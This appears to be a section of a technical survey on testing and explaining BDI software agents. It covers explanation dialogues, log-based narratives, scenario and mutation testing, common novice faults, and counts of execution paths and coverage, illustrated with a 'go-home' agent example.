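A tester who asks "why did you not cycle home?" has in mind a different run, in which the agent cycles. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, make that second run explicit. Each participant in their dialogue has a version of what happened, including the percepts, beliefs and plans. The participants start from an action that appears in only one version and work back to where the two diverge.

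In one example, a Mars rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving on to its destination. The questioner asks why it did not continue, and the rover asks why it should have. The questioner names the plan they expected it to follow and the three beliefs that plan required. The rover agrees that it was at the waypoint and had the goal of going further, but not that the terrain was safe, because at time 15 it had perceived that the terrain no longer was. The rover made no mistake, and the questioner's information was out of date.

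A dialogue can also end by revealing a plan that one participant lacks, or a disagreement about priority. In a second example, an inspection robot examines storage barrels when the questioner expected it to inspect a wall. Both plans were applicable, but the questioner ranked them in the opposite order from the robot.

Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends, because each line of questioning either closes or moves to an earlier time, and none can go back past the start of the run. They also prove that if the two versions contain different actions, some dialogue will lead to a difference in percepts, plans or priorities that accounts for it, but a single dialogue may find only one of several disagreements. The proofs assume that both participants apply the agent's rules without error, whereas a person may forget a belief or misapply a rule. The published dialogues took place between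 two programs, one of them labelled "human", so they do not show whether people would find the method useful.

### From log entries to explanations

A domain expert may not want to discuss context conditions at all. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, therefore convert the log of a Jason agent into narratives for different readers. Their example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, subject to a daily limit of ten. When the robot refuses a request, the three narratives might include the following:

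| Level | Reader | What the narrative includes |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Programmer | The reasoning cycle, the full text of the plan, the steps that compose and send the message |
| Design | Software designer | The goal, the lack of an applicable plan, the plan that handles the failure |
| Domain | Owner | The request, the check against the daily limit, the refusal |

The implementation level stays close to the raw log. An earlier paper, *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023), lists the events at this level, including new percepts and messages, changes to beliefs, and goals that the agent achieves, drops or fails to achieve. To produce the design level, the software looks for patterns among these events and replaces each pattern with a single, more general event. Every event at a higher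 level must correspond to at least one event below it, so a reader can trace a general statement back to the log.

An explanation then contains only the events from the narrative that led to the one in question. The 2025 prototype produces the implementation and design levels. The domain level would need more knowledge about the application, and Yan and colleagues left it to future work.

These explanations have had little user testing. Koeman and colleagues, who also translate log entries into ordinary language, showed some explanations to the developers of a drone that inspects oil rigs. The developers thought their expert users would find the explanations useful, but the feedback was informal and no users took part.

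### What an accurate trace leaves out

A rule-based agent's decision trace can be a record of its actual computation rather than an account that another program composed afterwards. Winikoff defines the trace by adding an entry to each rule by which the interpreter executes a program, so the step that selects a plan also generates the entry for that selection. This is a good answer to the concern that a system's explanation of its own action may be plausible but have little to do with what caused the action.

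The reply applies only to the steps that the interpreter carries out. In Jadex, for example, the body of a plan is ordinary Java code. The trace can record that the agent chose the plan, but a decision inside the Java code will not appear unless the programmer logs it. Narratives in ordinary language are also written after the fact, even if every sentence corresponds to a log entry.

An accurate trace can also record a wrong rule working as written. In the code Yan and colleagues print, the beer robot refuses a request if it has already served *more than* ten beers. The robot updates the count after each delivery, so when the owner asks for an eleventh beer, the count is still ten and the robot delivers it. The trace would contain a true context condition and a successful plan, with nothing to mark the delivery as a mistake. To find the fault, someone has to compare the rule with the limit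 it was supposed to enforce.

Missing plans are harder to notice. When the go-home agent is stranded by a bus strike, steady rain and the lack of a train, its trace contains two inapplicable plans and one that failed, but nothing about walking the whole way. Two methods can reveal this gap, but only if a person has already thought of walking. A programmer could ask Winikoff's software why the agent did not walk home and learn that no plan for the goal contains this step. In Dennis and Oren's dialogue, a tester could propose a plan to walk the whole way, and the agent would reply that it is not in its library.

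Some checks can detect gaps without specifying what should fill them. Rodriguez and colleagues describe earlier work by Poutakidis and others, whose software reports when a goal has fewer applicable plans than the design requires. Sudeikat and colleagues check, when an agent starts, that every internal event its programmers declared triggers a plan. Neither would help with the strike, because the bus plan's context condition is always true, so the agent always has an applicable plan when it sets out for home.

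Long logs are impractical to read in full, so whoever shortens one has to guess which lines will matter. Koeman and colleagues omit the successful earlier steps of a plan because they expect end users to have little interest in them. Winikoff leaves out most of what happened between an agent acquiring a belief and using it, because a full list would make the useful part of the answer hard to find. Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest looking for log entries that match none of the written stories, because these may point to behaviour that nobody specified.

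In the bus example, a reader interested only in decisions might keep the "thinks" and "will" lines and discard the rest. The remaining lines would show an agent that considered three plans and chose the only applicable one. But the reader would have discarded `saw rain_stopped`, the only line in the trace that shows the belief about the rain was out of date.

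## Which faults have scenario tests been shown to find?

In software engineering, a fault is a mistake in a program, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that a fault causes when the program runs. A storyboard can reveal a fault only through a failure. Several research groups have studied which faults such checks reveal in agent programs. Most planted the faults themselves, in a log, a design or a program, and one study examined faults that students had made by accident.

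### Nine criteria and forty residents

Emergency services were already trialling the bushfire simulator when Rodriguez and colleagues tested it in 2022, and domain experts had accepted the simulation the researchers used. Nobody had written its requirements as stories, so the researchers worked with its developer to reconstruct them as three stories with nine acceptance criteria, made up of 35 Given, When and Then lines.

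The simulation contained thousands of residents. The researchers took four random samples of ten residents, which produced 41,005 log lines, and the testing software narrowed these down to the relevant cases.

| What the software counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Steps (one resident at one moment) | 37,980 |
| Cases in which a criterion's preconditions held | 220,812 |
| Cases in which its trigger also occurred | 7,462 |
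| Passes | 7,456 |
| Failures | 6 |

The second number is larger than the first because a single step can meet the preconditions of several criteria.

All six failures involved the same criterion, which requires a full-time resident whose anxiety reaches a second threshold to eventually start leaving the area. The simulation ended before these residents could adopt the goal of leaving, and all of them adopted it in a longer run. The experiment therefore found no fault in the agents, although according to the paper's abstract, the method uncovered unmet requirements in the application.

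The software reduced a very large log to six cases that people needed to examine. The 7,456 passes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers had derived the criteria from a program that experts already considered correct. Such criteria are more useful later, for checking whether the residents still behave as before when a programmer changes the simulator. The sample was also small, so a fault that affected one resident in a thousand would have had only about a 4% chance of affecting any of the forty.

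### What a failed criterion can mean

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish strong from weak failures as part of a wider fault model, which also covers log entries that match none of the stories. The go-home agent can illustrate each case.

| What the log shows | Classification | Possible explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger never occurs | Weak failure | The criterion is obsolete or, more likely, the runs are too limited | No train is ever late |
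| The trigger occurs, but never when the preconditions hold | Weak failure | The preconditions are too strict, or the designers misunderstood when the behaviour arises | Trains are late only on dry days, but the criterion requires rain |
| The trigger and preconditions hold, but the result does not follow | Strong failure | The agent has a fault, or the criterion is wrong | The agent never leaves the station |
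| An entry matches no criterion | Gap in the specification | A story is missing, too strict or incomplete, or the agent did something wrong | The agent returns to the office on its way to the bus stop |

The last case is the most promising for finding unexpected faults, although a person still has to decide whether the unmatched behaviour is wrong. The published results do not include a count of unmatched entries. Nine criteria would probably leave most of a 41,005-line log unmatched, so reviewers would need a way to filter out the harmless entries.

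### Thirty-five errors in the log

Because the first experiment involved no known faults, it could not show whether the software would detect one. For a second experiment, the researchers took a log in which ten residents had behaved correctly and made four altered copies containing 35 errors in total, all of which the software found.

Sixteen of the errors were strong failures. Five broke an "immediately" line, three an "eventually" line and eight a "never" line. The results list no errors for the fourth word in the notation, "always". The other 19 were weak failures in which the trigger occurred without the preconditions. More than half of the perfect score therefore comes from these weak failures, which need not indicate a fault in the agent under the researchers' own fault model.

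The researchers had also planted failures rather than faults, because they edited the log and not the program. Suppose the go-home agent's programmer forgets to include the rain in Plan B's context condition. An experimenter could imitate the resulting failure by editing the log so that the agent chooses the bicycle in the rain, and a criterion that forbids this would certainly fail. If the experimenter instead removed the rain from the condition itself, the result would depend on the storyboards. If every rainy storyboard has a punctual train, the agent takes the train each time and the log looks normal.

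The second experiment thus shows that the software detects a violation once it is in the log, but not how often a programming mistake would produce one. Rodriguez and colleagues propose systematically mutating BDI programs in future work to find out how many faults a reasonable set of criteria would detect.

### Checking the plans before anyone writes the code

A scenario can also reveal mistakes in an agent's design. In *Early Detection of Design Faults Relative to Requirement Specifications in Agent-Based Models*, Abushark, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015) compared Prometheus scenarios with diagrams of the agents' plans. Their software converts both into Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as steps occur. It finds every sequence of steps the plans allow and replays each on the scenario's net. A sequence fails if it is too short or too long, lacks a step, or has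 its steps in the wrong order. Designers often describe plans in more detail than scenarios, so the software also accepts a goal's sub-goals in place of the goal.

The test case was a conference management system in which an agent invites reviewers, collects their preferences, assigns papers and gathers the reviews. The researchers planted four defects in the design. The altered design allowed 12,951 sequences, and the software revealed all four defects.

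They then gave a corrected design to two people from outside the team who had experience with BDI agents and asked them to make small changes. This produced eleven altered designs, eight of which were defective with respect to the scenario. The software detected only four of the eight, though it raised no false alarms. (The paper's text claims 8 correct classifications out of 12, but its results table lists 11 designs and 7 correct classifications.)

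The software detected all three harmful deletions but only one of the five additions. An agent's plans usually serve several scenarios, so the software ignores any step that does not belong to the scenario it is checking. If a designer added a shopping trip to the go-home agent's train plan, the software would ignore it as long as the remaining steps matched. Abushark and colleagues accept this limitation for now because ignoring extra steps avoids false alarms, and they suggest checking all the scenarios together in future.

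Listing every sequence also becomes slow as designs grow. One artificial design with 61 plans allowed more than five billion sequences, and extracting them took about 17 hours. A design with 33 plans, which Abushark and colleagues consider quite large by the standards of their industrial projects, took 38 seconds.

*Agent Design Consistency Checking via Planning* (Yadav, Thangarajah and Sardina, 2017) replaced the list with a search by an automated planner, a program that looks for a series of actions leading to a given goal. The goal is a run of the design that contains the scenario's steps in the right order. The planner can skip a step of the scenario or swap two neighbouring steps, but each change carries a high penalty, so it does this only when it finds no other solution. In the paper's example, the scenario requires a bookselling agent to check its stock before taking payment, but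 the agent's plan goes straight from the order to the payment. The planner therefore skips the stock check, which shows the designer where the mismatch is.

Yadav and colleagues tested the method on 16,088 randomly generated problems in 36 categories, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The planner finished every problem in the categories with smaller designs and at least 52% in each of the others. In most categories with the largest designs, two model checkers, which search a system's possible states exhaustively, finished fewer than 5% of the problems. In one category of moderate size, the planner took an average of 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.3 and 22.3 seconds for the model checkers. These results measure speed and do not show how many human design mistakes the method would find, because the inconsistent designs among the problems were randomly generated.

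The planning method is also less strict. Abushark and colleagues require every sequence in the design to fit the scenario, whereas Yadav and colleagues require only that at least one run does. A go-home design could pass if one run follows the scenario, even if the agent's other plans violate it. That run can also contain extra steps, so unwanted additions remain hard to detect.

Neither method covers context conditions, because in both, a plan's design consists of its trigger and the steps it leads to. Either could reveal that the designers had left the punctuality check out of Plan A, but not that they had forgotten to account for rain in Plan B.

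### Changing the program itself

Mutation testing avoids the problem with edited logs because it changes the program, and any failure then comes from running the tests. It assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes reasonably imitate their mistakes. It also assumes that tests that detect simple faults will detect more complex ones.

The tool in Rodriguez and colleagues' drone study changed Java code. In *Mutation Testing for Jason Agents*, Huang, Alexander and Clark (2014) instead proposed 24 kinds of change to Jason programs and built a tool that makes 13 of them. For example, it can delete a belief, a plan or a plan's context condition, swap two neighbouring steps, or redirect a message to the wrong agent.

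They tried it on a cleaning robot that comes as an example with Jason. The robot searches a grid row by row. When it finds a piece of garbage, it carries the garbage to an incinerator, returns to where it found it and continues searching. The researchers wrote ten tests that met several existing standards for covering the agent's plans. The tests differed in the positions of the incinerator and the garbage, and in how likely the robot was to succeed at picking something up. A test detected a mutant if any garbage was left when the time ran out.

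Many of the undetected mutants were equivalent to the original program under this criterion, but one had a real fault. The original robot replaced its belief about where it last found garbage each time it found another piece, whereas the mutant added a new belief and kept the old ones. On its way back from the incinerator, the mutant could cross an earlier location, conclude that it had arrived and resume its slow search too soon. It might then run out of time before collecting everything.

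None of the ten tests revealed this fault because, by chance, the robot never crossed an earlier location on its way back. Huang and colleagues had to add a test in which one piece of garbage lay on the route between the incinerator and another piece that the robot would find later, in a different row. Someone who didn't already suspect the fault probably wouldn't think of this arrangement.

The tests missed the fault partly because they checked only whether the grid was clean. A different oracle would have exposed it without the arrangement. The mutant held two beliefs about the "last" location as soon as it had found garbage in two places, so any test with two pieces of garbage would have failed if it had also checked that the robot never held more than one such belief.

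Equivalent mutants also make detection rates hard to interpret. In the drone study, one surviving mutant changed a rule that resets the drone's position to zero if it is below zero, so that the rule also applied at exactly zero. No test could detect this change, because resetting zero to zero has no effect. The study's detection rate was 92%, or 95% without the mutants in code that the tests never reached. Rodriguez and colleagues obtained these rates with their own tests on their own small example, so they are a poor basis for predicting how well tests of other agents would do.

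### The mistakes that novices make

Mutants are useful only if they resemble the faults programmers produce. Winikoff (2014), in *Novice Programmers' Faults & Failures in GOAL Programs*, studied 55 programs that first-year students at Delft wrote for an assignment. Each program controlled an agent that searched rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a specified order. A GOAL program chooses actions with rules of the form "if this condition holds, do this", and by default it uses the first rule that can be carried out.

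Winikoff ran more than 7,300 tests on each program. Two were example scenarios from the assignment, ten were random, and the rest covered every possible starting arrangement for two small versions of the task. Four programs did not run, and only ten passed every test. He left out five that needed more than ten corrections, then repaired the remaining 36 and classified their faults.

| Fault | Programs with at least one |
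|---|---|
| Rules in the wrong order | 19 |
| Condition too weak | 15 |
| More than one action on the environment in a single rule | 9 |
| Missing action in a rule | 8 |
| Condition too strong | 7 |
| Wrong definition of an action | 6 |

Faults in the conditions or the order of the rules appeared in 31 of the 36 programs, and 14 of those had no other kind of fault. The two are closely related, because the order would not matter if the conditions allowed only one rule to apply at a time. The third fault in the table is specific to GOAL, which permits only one action on the environment per rule.

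One agent delivered a block and then kept trying forever to fetch it again, although it no longer existed. The agent's rule matched any block of the next required colour, including those it had already delivered. This fault should appear only if the order includes the same colour twice, so the agent would probably pass a storyboard with an order for a red block and then a blue one.

The results suggest that decision-level storyboards test the right part of the program. Suppose the designers of the go-home agent put the bus plan first. Its context condition is always true, so the agent would take the bus every day and always get home. A test of the outcome would pass, but a storyboard that calls for the train when one is imminent would fail. To find this kind of fault, a storyboard has to include situations where more than one plan is applicable and specify which one the agent should choose.

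The other methods are less suited to these faults. The two design-time checks leave out context conditions. Huang and colleagues' tool can delete a whole context condition. Deleting only part of one would match the students' mistakes more closely, but they had proposed that change and not yet implemented it. None of their 24 changes alters the order of an agent's plans, and the drone study's tool cannot easily do so either. A high mutation score from these tools would therefore be weak evidence that tests can find the most common fault in Winikoff's sample.

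Experienced programmers may make different mistakes from the students Winikoff studied, who worked on a single, fairly simple task and had probably corrected the most obvious faults before submitting. His tests were also lenient, since a program passed if it delivered the required blocks, even if it also delivered wrong ones. GOAL's rules have no triggering event and can apply repeatedly, which makes endless loops more likely than in AgentSpeak. Winikoff still expected the problems with conditions and order to arise in other agent languages.

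### Faults the test's author did not have in mind

None of these studies measures how often hand-written scenarios catch faults that the scenario writers had not anticipated. A development team would most like to know this rate, because programmers can simply correct the faults they already suspect.

The results so far give some reason to expect the detection rate to be well below 100%. The researchers' software found all 35 errors they planted in the bushfire logs and all four they planted in the conference design, but only four of the eight defects that outsiders introduced into the conference design. Eight defects are too few to give a reliable rate, but the four misses had a common cause that the researchers' own four defects had not revealed.

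Mutation testing comes closer, because a tool generates the faults without regard to what the test's author expected. But the 92% in the drone study is for artificial faults in Java code, and a real misunderstanding of the requirements can affect both the program and its tests. If the designers of the go-home agent all believe that "has a bicycle" means owning one, they will write both the context condition and the storyboard that way, and no small change to the code would reveal their mistake.

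Measuring directly which faults storyboards find would require one group to write storyboards from a specification and another to program the agent independently. The researchers would run the storyboards first, then use a much larger set of tests to find the faults the storyboards missed. Winikoff's study had most of these elements: 41 faulty programs, two example scenarios from the assignment and thousands of further tests. However, the paper does not report results for each test, so it is unclear how many of the 41 programs passed both examples.

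## How many scenarios would it take to cover a BDI agent's behaviour?

A storyboard takes an agent along one route through its plans, so covering every route would take at least one storyboard per route. Winikoff and Cranefield worked out how to count the routes. Their standard, all-paths coverage, requires a set of tests to exercise every complete route at least once. The plans in their main analysis contain no loops, which avoids a common objection that the standard is impractical because a program with a loop has infinitely many paths. They chose this standard because an agent's history can affect its behaviour, and pursuing a goal after a failed plan may differ from pursuing it at the start.

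A path records which plans and actions the agent tried and whether they succeeded, but not what the agent believed. The go-home agent that took the bus because it wrongly believed it was raining followed the same path as an agent that took the bus for a good reason. Even one storyboard per path would therefore leave some situations untested.

### Runs in which nothing fails

The count uses a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it and each plan branches into its sub-goals. An agent needs only one plan to achieve a goal, so the number of ways to achieve the goal is the sum of the numbers of ways to carry out its alternative plans. The agent must achieve all of a plan's sub-goals, so the number of ways to carry out the plan is the product of the numbers of ways to achieve each sub-goal.

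Winikoff and Cranefield start with a regular tree. Every goal has *j* applicable plans, every plan above the bottom level has *k* sub-goals, and there are *d* levels of goals. The plans at the bottom contain only actions. If S(d) is the number of successful runs for a tree with *d* levels, then:

```
S(1) = j
S(2) = j × S(1)^k = j^(k + 1)
S(3) = j × S(2)^k = j^(k² + k + 1)
S(d) = j^((k^d − 1) / (k − 1))        for k above 1
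```

The exponent is the number of goals the agent pursues in a single run, and the agent has *j* plans to choose from for each goal. With two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and three levels, the agent pursues 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 goals, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible runs. With three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan, still over three levels, it pursues 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 goals, which gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 possible runs.

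### What failures and retries add

The go-home agent has few enough runs to count by hand with the same definitions. It has one goal and no sub-goals, so if nothing fails there are three runs, one for each plan.

Each action can fail, which ends the plan. The train and bus plans have four actions each, so each can fail in four ways, while the bicycle plan can fail in only one. If the agent never tries another plan, there are 3 successful runs and 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 failed ones, for a total of 12 runs.

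If the agent does retry, and any plan it has not yet tried can become applicable after a failure, it can try the plans in any order.

| Plans that fail | Result | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gets home | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| One | Gets home | 2 × (4 + 1 + 4) | 18 |
| Two | Gets home | 2 × (4×1 + 4×4 + 1×4) | 48 |
| All three | Does not get home | 6 × (4×1×4) | 96 |

After one plan fails, either of the other two can succeed, which explains the first factor of 2. Two plans can fail in two orders, and three can fail in six. The total is 165 runs, of which 69 succeed and 96 fail. The delayed-train storyboard covers one of the 165, in which the train plan fails at its second action and the bus plan succeeds.

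The 165 runs do not include the case of a bus strike in steady rain with no train, where the agent tries one plan and then has no other applicable plan. The bus plan, Plan C, is always applicable, so the agent can run out of plans only after that one has failed. Including such endings would add 44 runs. Winikoff and Cranefield leave them out of their equations and note that their totals are therefore too low.

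The effect of retrying compounds in a tree with several levels. If all the plans for a sub-goal fail, the plan above it fails too, and the agent tries an alternative to that plan, with sub-goals of its own. If each goal has two plans, and each plan has two sub-goals with one action before, between and after them, one level of goals gives 6 runs, two levels give 2,946, and three give about 24.5 trillion.

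Winikoff and Cranefield's main results cover four trees:

| j | k | d | Goals | Actions | Successful, no retries | Failed, no retries | Successful, with retries | Failed, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 62 | 128 | 614 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 91 | 363 | 1,594,323 | 6,337,425 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 259 | 776 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 6.52 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
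| 3 | 4 | 3 | 157 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 4.18 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

They had expected large numbers for deep and bushy trees, but the effect of retrying a goal with a different plan after one fails surprised them. In the smallest tree, it multiplies the number of successful runs by about 50 billion. The totals are finite only because the interpreter never reuses a failed plan for the same goal; otherwise, an agent could repeat one failing plan forever.

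### Two goals at once

These totals assume that the agent pursues one goal and works through its sub-goals in sequence. If it alternates between two intentions of *l* steps each, the number of possible orders is

```
(2l)! / (l! × l!)
```

For two four-step intentions, this is 40,320 / (24 × 24) = 70. The go-home agent could therefore have 70 ways to interleave its bus journey with a four-step plan for ordering groceries, even if every action succeeded. Two ten-step intentions have 184,756 possible orders. If each goal can also be achieved in several ways, the total is multiplied by the number of ways to achieve each one.

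Many of these orders would make no practical difference. It rarely matters whether the agent chooses the vegetables before or after it reaches the bus stop. But it might matter if the agent booked a six o'clock delivery before discovering that the train was late. Winikoff and Cranefield suggest studying which orders are equivalent, since a tester would need to try only one from each group of equivalent orders.

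### Are real agents like this?

Winikoff and Cranefield call their assumptions about the shape of the tree "clearly unrealistic". Real goals vary in how many applicable plans they have, and real plans vary in how many sub-goals they have. The researchers therefore extended the equations to trees where the number of plans varies from level to level, and to trees where a plan can post its own goal again. One of these recursive trees has two plans, one a single action and the other an action followed by the original goal. With a limit of 62 actions per run, it still allows about 3.8 × 10¹³ successful runs.

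They also checked their model of execution on JACK, an industrial BDI platform. They programmed two small trees and made JACK go through every choice of plan and every combination of successful and failed actions. JACK produced exactly the 6 and 162 runs that the model predicted. This confirms that the model matches how JACK retries plans, but it does not show how large the trees that developers build are.

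The analysis used a published design from Daimler, the car manufacturer, where Burmeister and colleagues had built a BDI system for managing business processes. The design's goal-plan tree has 57 goals, and the agent chooses between plans only at the bottom level. Without retries, there are 294,912 successful runs. With retries, there are about 9.66 × 10¹¹ if each plan has one action and 2.98 × 10²⁰ if each has four.

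The lower figure is smaller than the one for the regular tree with only 21 goals, so regular trees can greatly exaggerate the number of paths. Even the lower figure is far more than anyone could test. Burmeister and colleagues had specified ten test scenarios, and they reported that one of the big challenges of testing was finding context conditions that worked correctly in all ten, because many conditions shared variables and changing one value could affect a large part of the process.

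The totals may also include paths that context conditions rule out. The analysis starts with plans that are already applicable and does not model the conditions that made them so. If it rains throughout the go-home agent's run, the bicycle plan is never available, and the same calculation for the train and bus plans alone gives 42 paths instead of 165. The Daimler system had about 100 context variables, and its conditions may rule out many of the combinations included in its total. Winikoff and Cranefield analysed the system's published design and could not run the system, so the number of paths it could actually take is unknown.

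### Comparison with ordinary programs

All-paths coverage might be infeasible for any program of reasonable size. To find out whether BDI agents are especially hard to test, Winikoff and Cranefield compared them with procedural programs made up of sequences of statements and choices between alternatives, again excluding loops.

A procedural program has the most paths for its size when it is a sequence of three-way choices. If the number of statements *m* is a multiple of three and at least six, such a program has 3^(m/3) paths. A program with 62 statements can have at most about 7 billion paths, while the BDI tree with 62 actions has about 3,500 times as many. Most procedural programs have far fewer paths than the maximum. Across all possible programs with nine statements, the average is about six paths and the maximum is 27.

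However, this comparison gives BDI programs an extra source of paths, because their actions can fail while a procedural program's statements always succeed. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) addressed this by adding exception handling to the procedural programs, so that they could also respond to errors. BDI programs still had more paths, even when the procedural programs had unrealistically many exception handlers.

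### How likely the failed runs are

Retrying can make an agent less likely to fail even when there are more failed paths than successful ones, because the paths are not equally likely. Suppose each of the go-home agent's actions has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. The train and bus plans then each fail about 18.5% of the time, and the bicycle plan fails 5% of the time. If an untried plan is always available, all three fail in only about 0.17% of runs, even though more than half of the 165 paths end this way.

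Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the chances of failure for larger trees with three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan. These figures also assume a 5% chance that any given action fails:

| Levels of goals | Goal fails, no retries | Goal fails, with retries | Goal fails, with retries and a 5% chance of no applicable plan at each choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.64% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 72% | 0.81% | 12.8% |
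| 4 | 98% | 0.86% | 16.5% |

Without retries, a larger tree contains more actions whose failure can make the top-level goal fail, whereas with retries a goal fails only if all its plans fail. Designers could make the agent easier to test by turning off retries, but Winikoff and Cranefield reject this because the agent would lose its ability to recover.

The last column suggests that missing plans and overly strict context conditions can do more damage than unreliable actions. The other percentages depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. A storm could stop both trains and buses on the same evening, and having alternatives would then help the go-home agent much less than the calculation implies.

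Long chains of failures are rare, so a team could wait a very long time to observe them in ordinary use. The team can force them in a scripted environment, but has to choose which ones. It could concentrate on runs with few failures. For the go-home agent, 21 storyboards would cover every path with at most one failed action. These are the three ordinary journeys and the 18 in which one action fails and the second plan succeeds.

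This works less well for large agents. A regular tree with three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan and three levels has about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths in which no more than a tenth of the actions fail. Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI system cannot assure its correctness.

### Covering every branch once

All-paths coverage is a very strict standard. Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, repeated the analysis for all-edges coverage, which requires the tests to exercise every branch at least once, including each choice of plan and the success and failure of each action. This takes far fewer tests. The last column of the table below gives the most tests that a procedural program of the same size could need if about 1% of its statements were exception handlers, the upper end of what studies of real programs had found.

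| Goals | Actions | BDI program, 2016 analysis | BDI program, 2017 analysis | Procedural program with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 62 | 78 | 141 | 122 |
| 91 | 363 | 2,961 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 259 | 776 | 808 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 157 | 627 | 4,767 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

The 2017 analysis probably also counts the cases in which no plan is applicable. Adding a branch for this case at every choice in the 2016 equations raises the first figure from 78 to exactly 141.

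The largest tree needs relatively few tests because it has only two plans per goal. It needs fewer than a procedural program of the same size might. In the other three cases, the BDI program needs more tests than the procedural one. Turning off retries has an enormous effect on the number of paths but makes little difference to all-edges coverage.

Winikoff considers these numbers small enough to be feasible. That is plausible if a program generates the tests, but writing 808 storyboards by hand would be a major project. He also stresses that engineers regard all-edges coverage as a minimum, and that it may be too weak for agents because their behaviour depends on what has already happened.

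The go-home agent shows what this weaker standard leaves out. The 2016 equations give 37 tests for it, compared with 165 paths. The difference is easiest to see in the runs that start with the train:

```
All paths:  1 success + (4 ways to fail × 15 ways to continue) = 61
All edges:  1 success + 11 tests that begin with a failed train plan = 12
```

Eleven tests are enough to include all four ways the train plan can fail and every branch that can follow, even if they don't combine each failure with each continuation.

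All-edges coverage would probably expose the ambiguous bicycle condition, because it requires at least one test in which the agent selects the bicycle plan after the bus plan has failed. By then, the agent has usually left the bicycle behind.

Tests could miss a fault that depends on a particular combination of events. Suppose the agent always carries a folding bicycle and pays its fare when it boards a train or bus. In one test, the train is late and the agent takes the bus. In another, the train breaks down after the agent has paid, and the agent cycles home. Together these tests cover the breakdown and the switch from train to bus, but neither checks whether the agent can still afford the bus after paying for the train. A complete set of 37 tests could cover every branch without including that case.

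### Testing an agent in parts

The number of paths grows so quickly because the possibilities for different sub-goals multiply. If developers could test each sub-goal separately, the possibilities would add up instead. In the smallest tree in Winikoff and Cranefield's table, testers could do this by replacing each sub-goal with a stand-in that either succeeds or fails. Each of the 16 goals at the bottom would need 6 tests, and each of the 5 goals above them would need 62, because both of its plans have five steps that can fail. This makes 406 tests, compared with 24.5 trillion for the complete tree.

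The saving depends on each sub-goal behaving the same way wherever it occurs. Winikoff and Cranefield doubt that testers can rely on this, because it is hard to cover every situation in which an agent might attempt a sub-goal. A separate test of cycling home would probably start at the office, where the bicycle is. The test would pass, but the original agent would fail if it tried to cycle after walking to the station. To find this fault, the tester would have to think of starting the plan at the station, and so would need to know something about what the rest of the agent might do first.

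Other researchers have nevertheless developed ways to test agents in parts. Zhang, Thangarajah and Padgham used Prometheus designs to identify units to test, such as plans and events, and the ways each could fail. In *Seamless Integration and Testing for MAS Engineering* (2021), Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers respond to the results on path and branch coverage. They accept that testing every possible failure can easily become infeasible, and they consider even the all-edges totals too high. But they argue that developers can use ordinary software-testing tools to check the behaviours and failures that matter most.

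Their framework translates agent programs into Scala, a general-purpose programming language, so that existing tools can test them. In their example, worker agents pass tokens around a ring and report to a master agent when they finish. To test one worker, they replaced the master and the neighbouring worker with stand-ins. Three tests checked that the worker correctly identified its neighbour, passed on a token with its counter reduced by one, and reported when the counter reached zero.

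Two further tests checked that the worker failed as expected. When told to join a ring with −1 members, it should find no applicable plan, and when given an unknown goal, it should have no relevant plan. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues then tested the complete system with 100 workers and 50 tokens, checking that it finished within ten seconds and that the agents sent 250 token messages and 50 completion messages, as the protocol required.

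Such a combination of tests can find faults in individual plans and in the messages between agents. It provides less evidence about recovery from failure, which accounts for most of the paths in a BDI program. The worker's plans have no sub-goals, and none of the tests made a plan fail partway through so that the agent had to try another. The worker tests exercised 11 of the 12 branches in the generated code, according to a standard coverage tool. They missed the branch in which the plan for passing on a token fails.

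## What do passed scenarios say about situations nobody wrote down?

After every storyboard has passed, the team still has to decide what to expect in situations that none of them describes. The execution cycle provides part of the answer, because the interpreter chooses a plan from a small amount of information. Two situations that supply the same information lead to the same choice, even if they differ in every other way.

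### What carries over to a new situation

In Winikoff and Cranefield's pseudocode for the cycle, the choice of plan depends on the event, the plan library, the beliefs that the context conditions mention, and the plans the agent has already tried for the same goal. Once a platform fixes the selection rule, such as the first applicable plan in the order train, bicycle, bus, nothing else affects the choice. An agent that passed a storyboard with rain and an imminent train will therefore start Plan A on any other evening when it believes it is raining and a train is imminent, whatever the date or the ticket price. If the agent is pursuing several goals at once, its other intentions have to match too, because the interpreter also selects which intention to advance next.

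For the go-home agent, this makes it possible to test every choice of plan. The context conditions mention three beliefs (rain, bicycle, imminent train), which can be true or false in eight combinations. The agent can have tried seven sets of plans and still have at least one left to try. At most 56 short tests (8 × 7) would therefore cover every choice the agent can make for this goal, compared with the 165 paths those choices can produce. The Daimler system has about 100 context variables, and even with only two values each, they would have about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to test.

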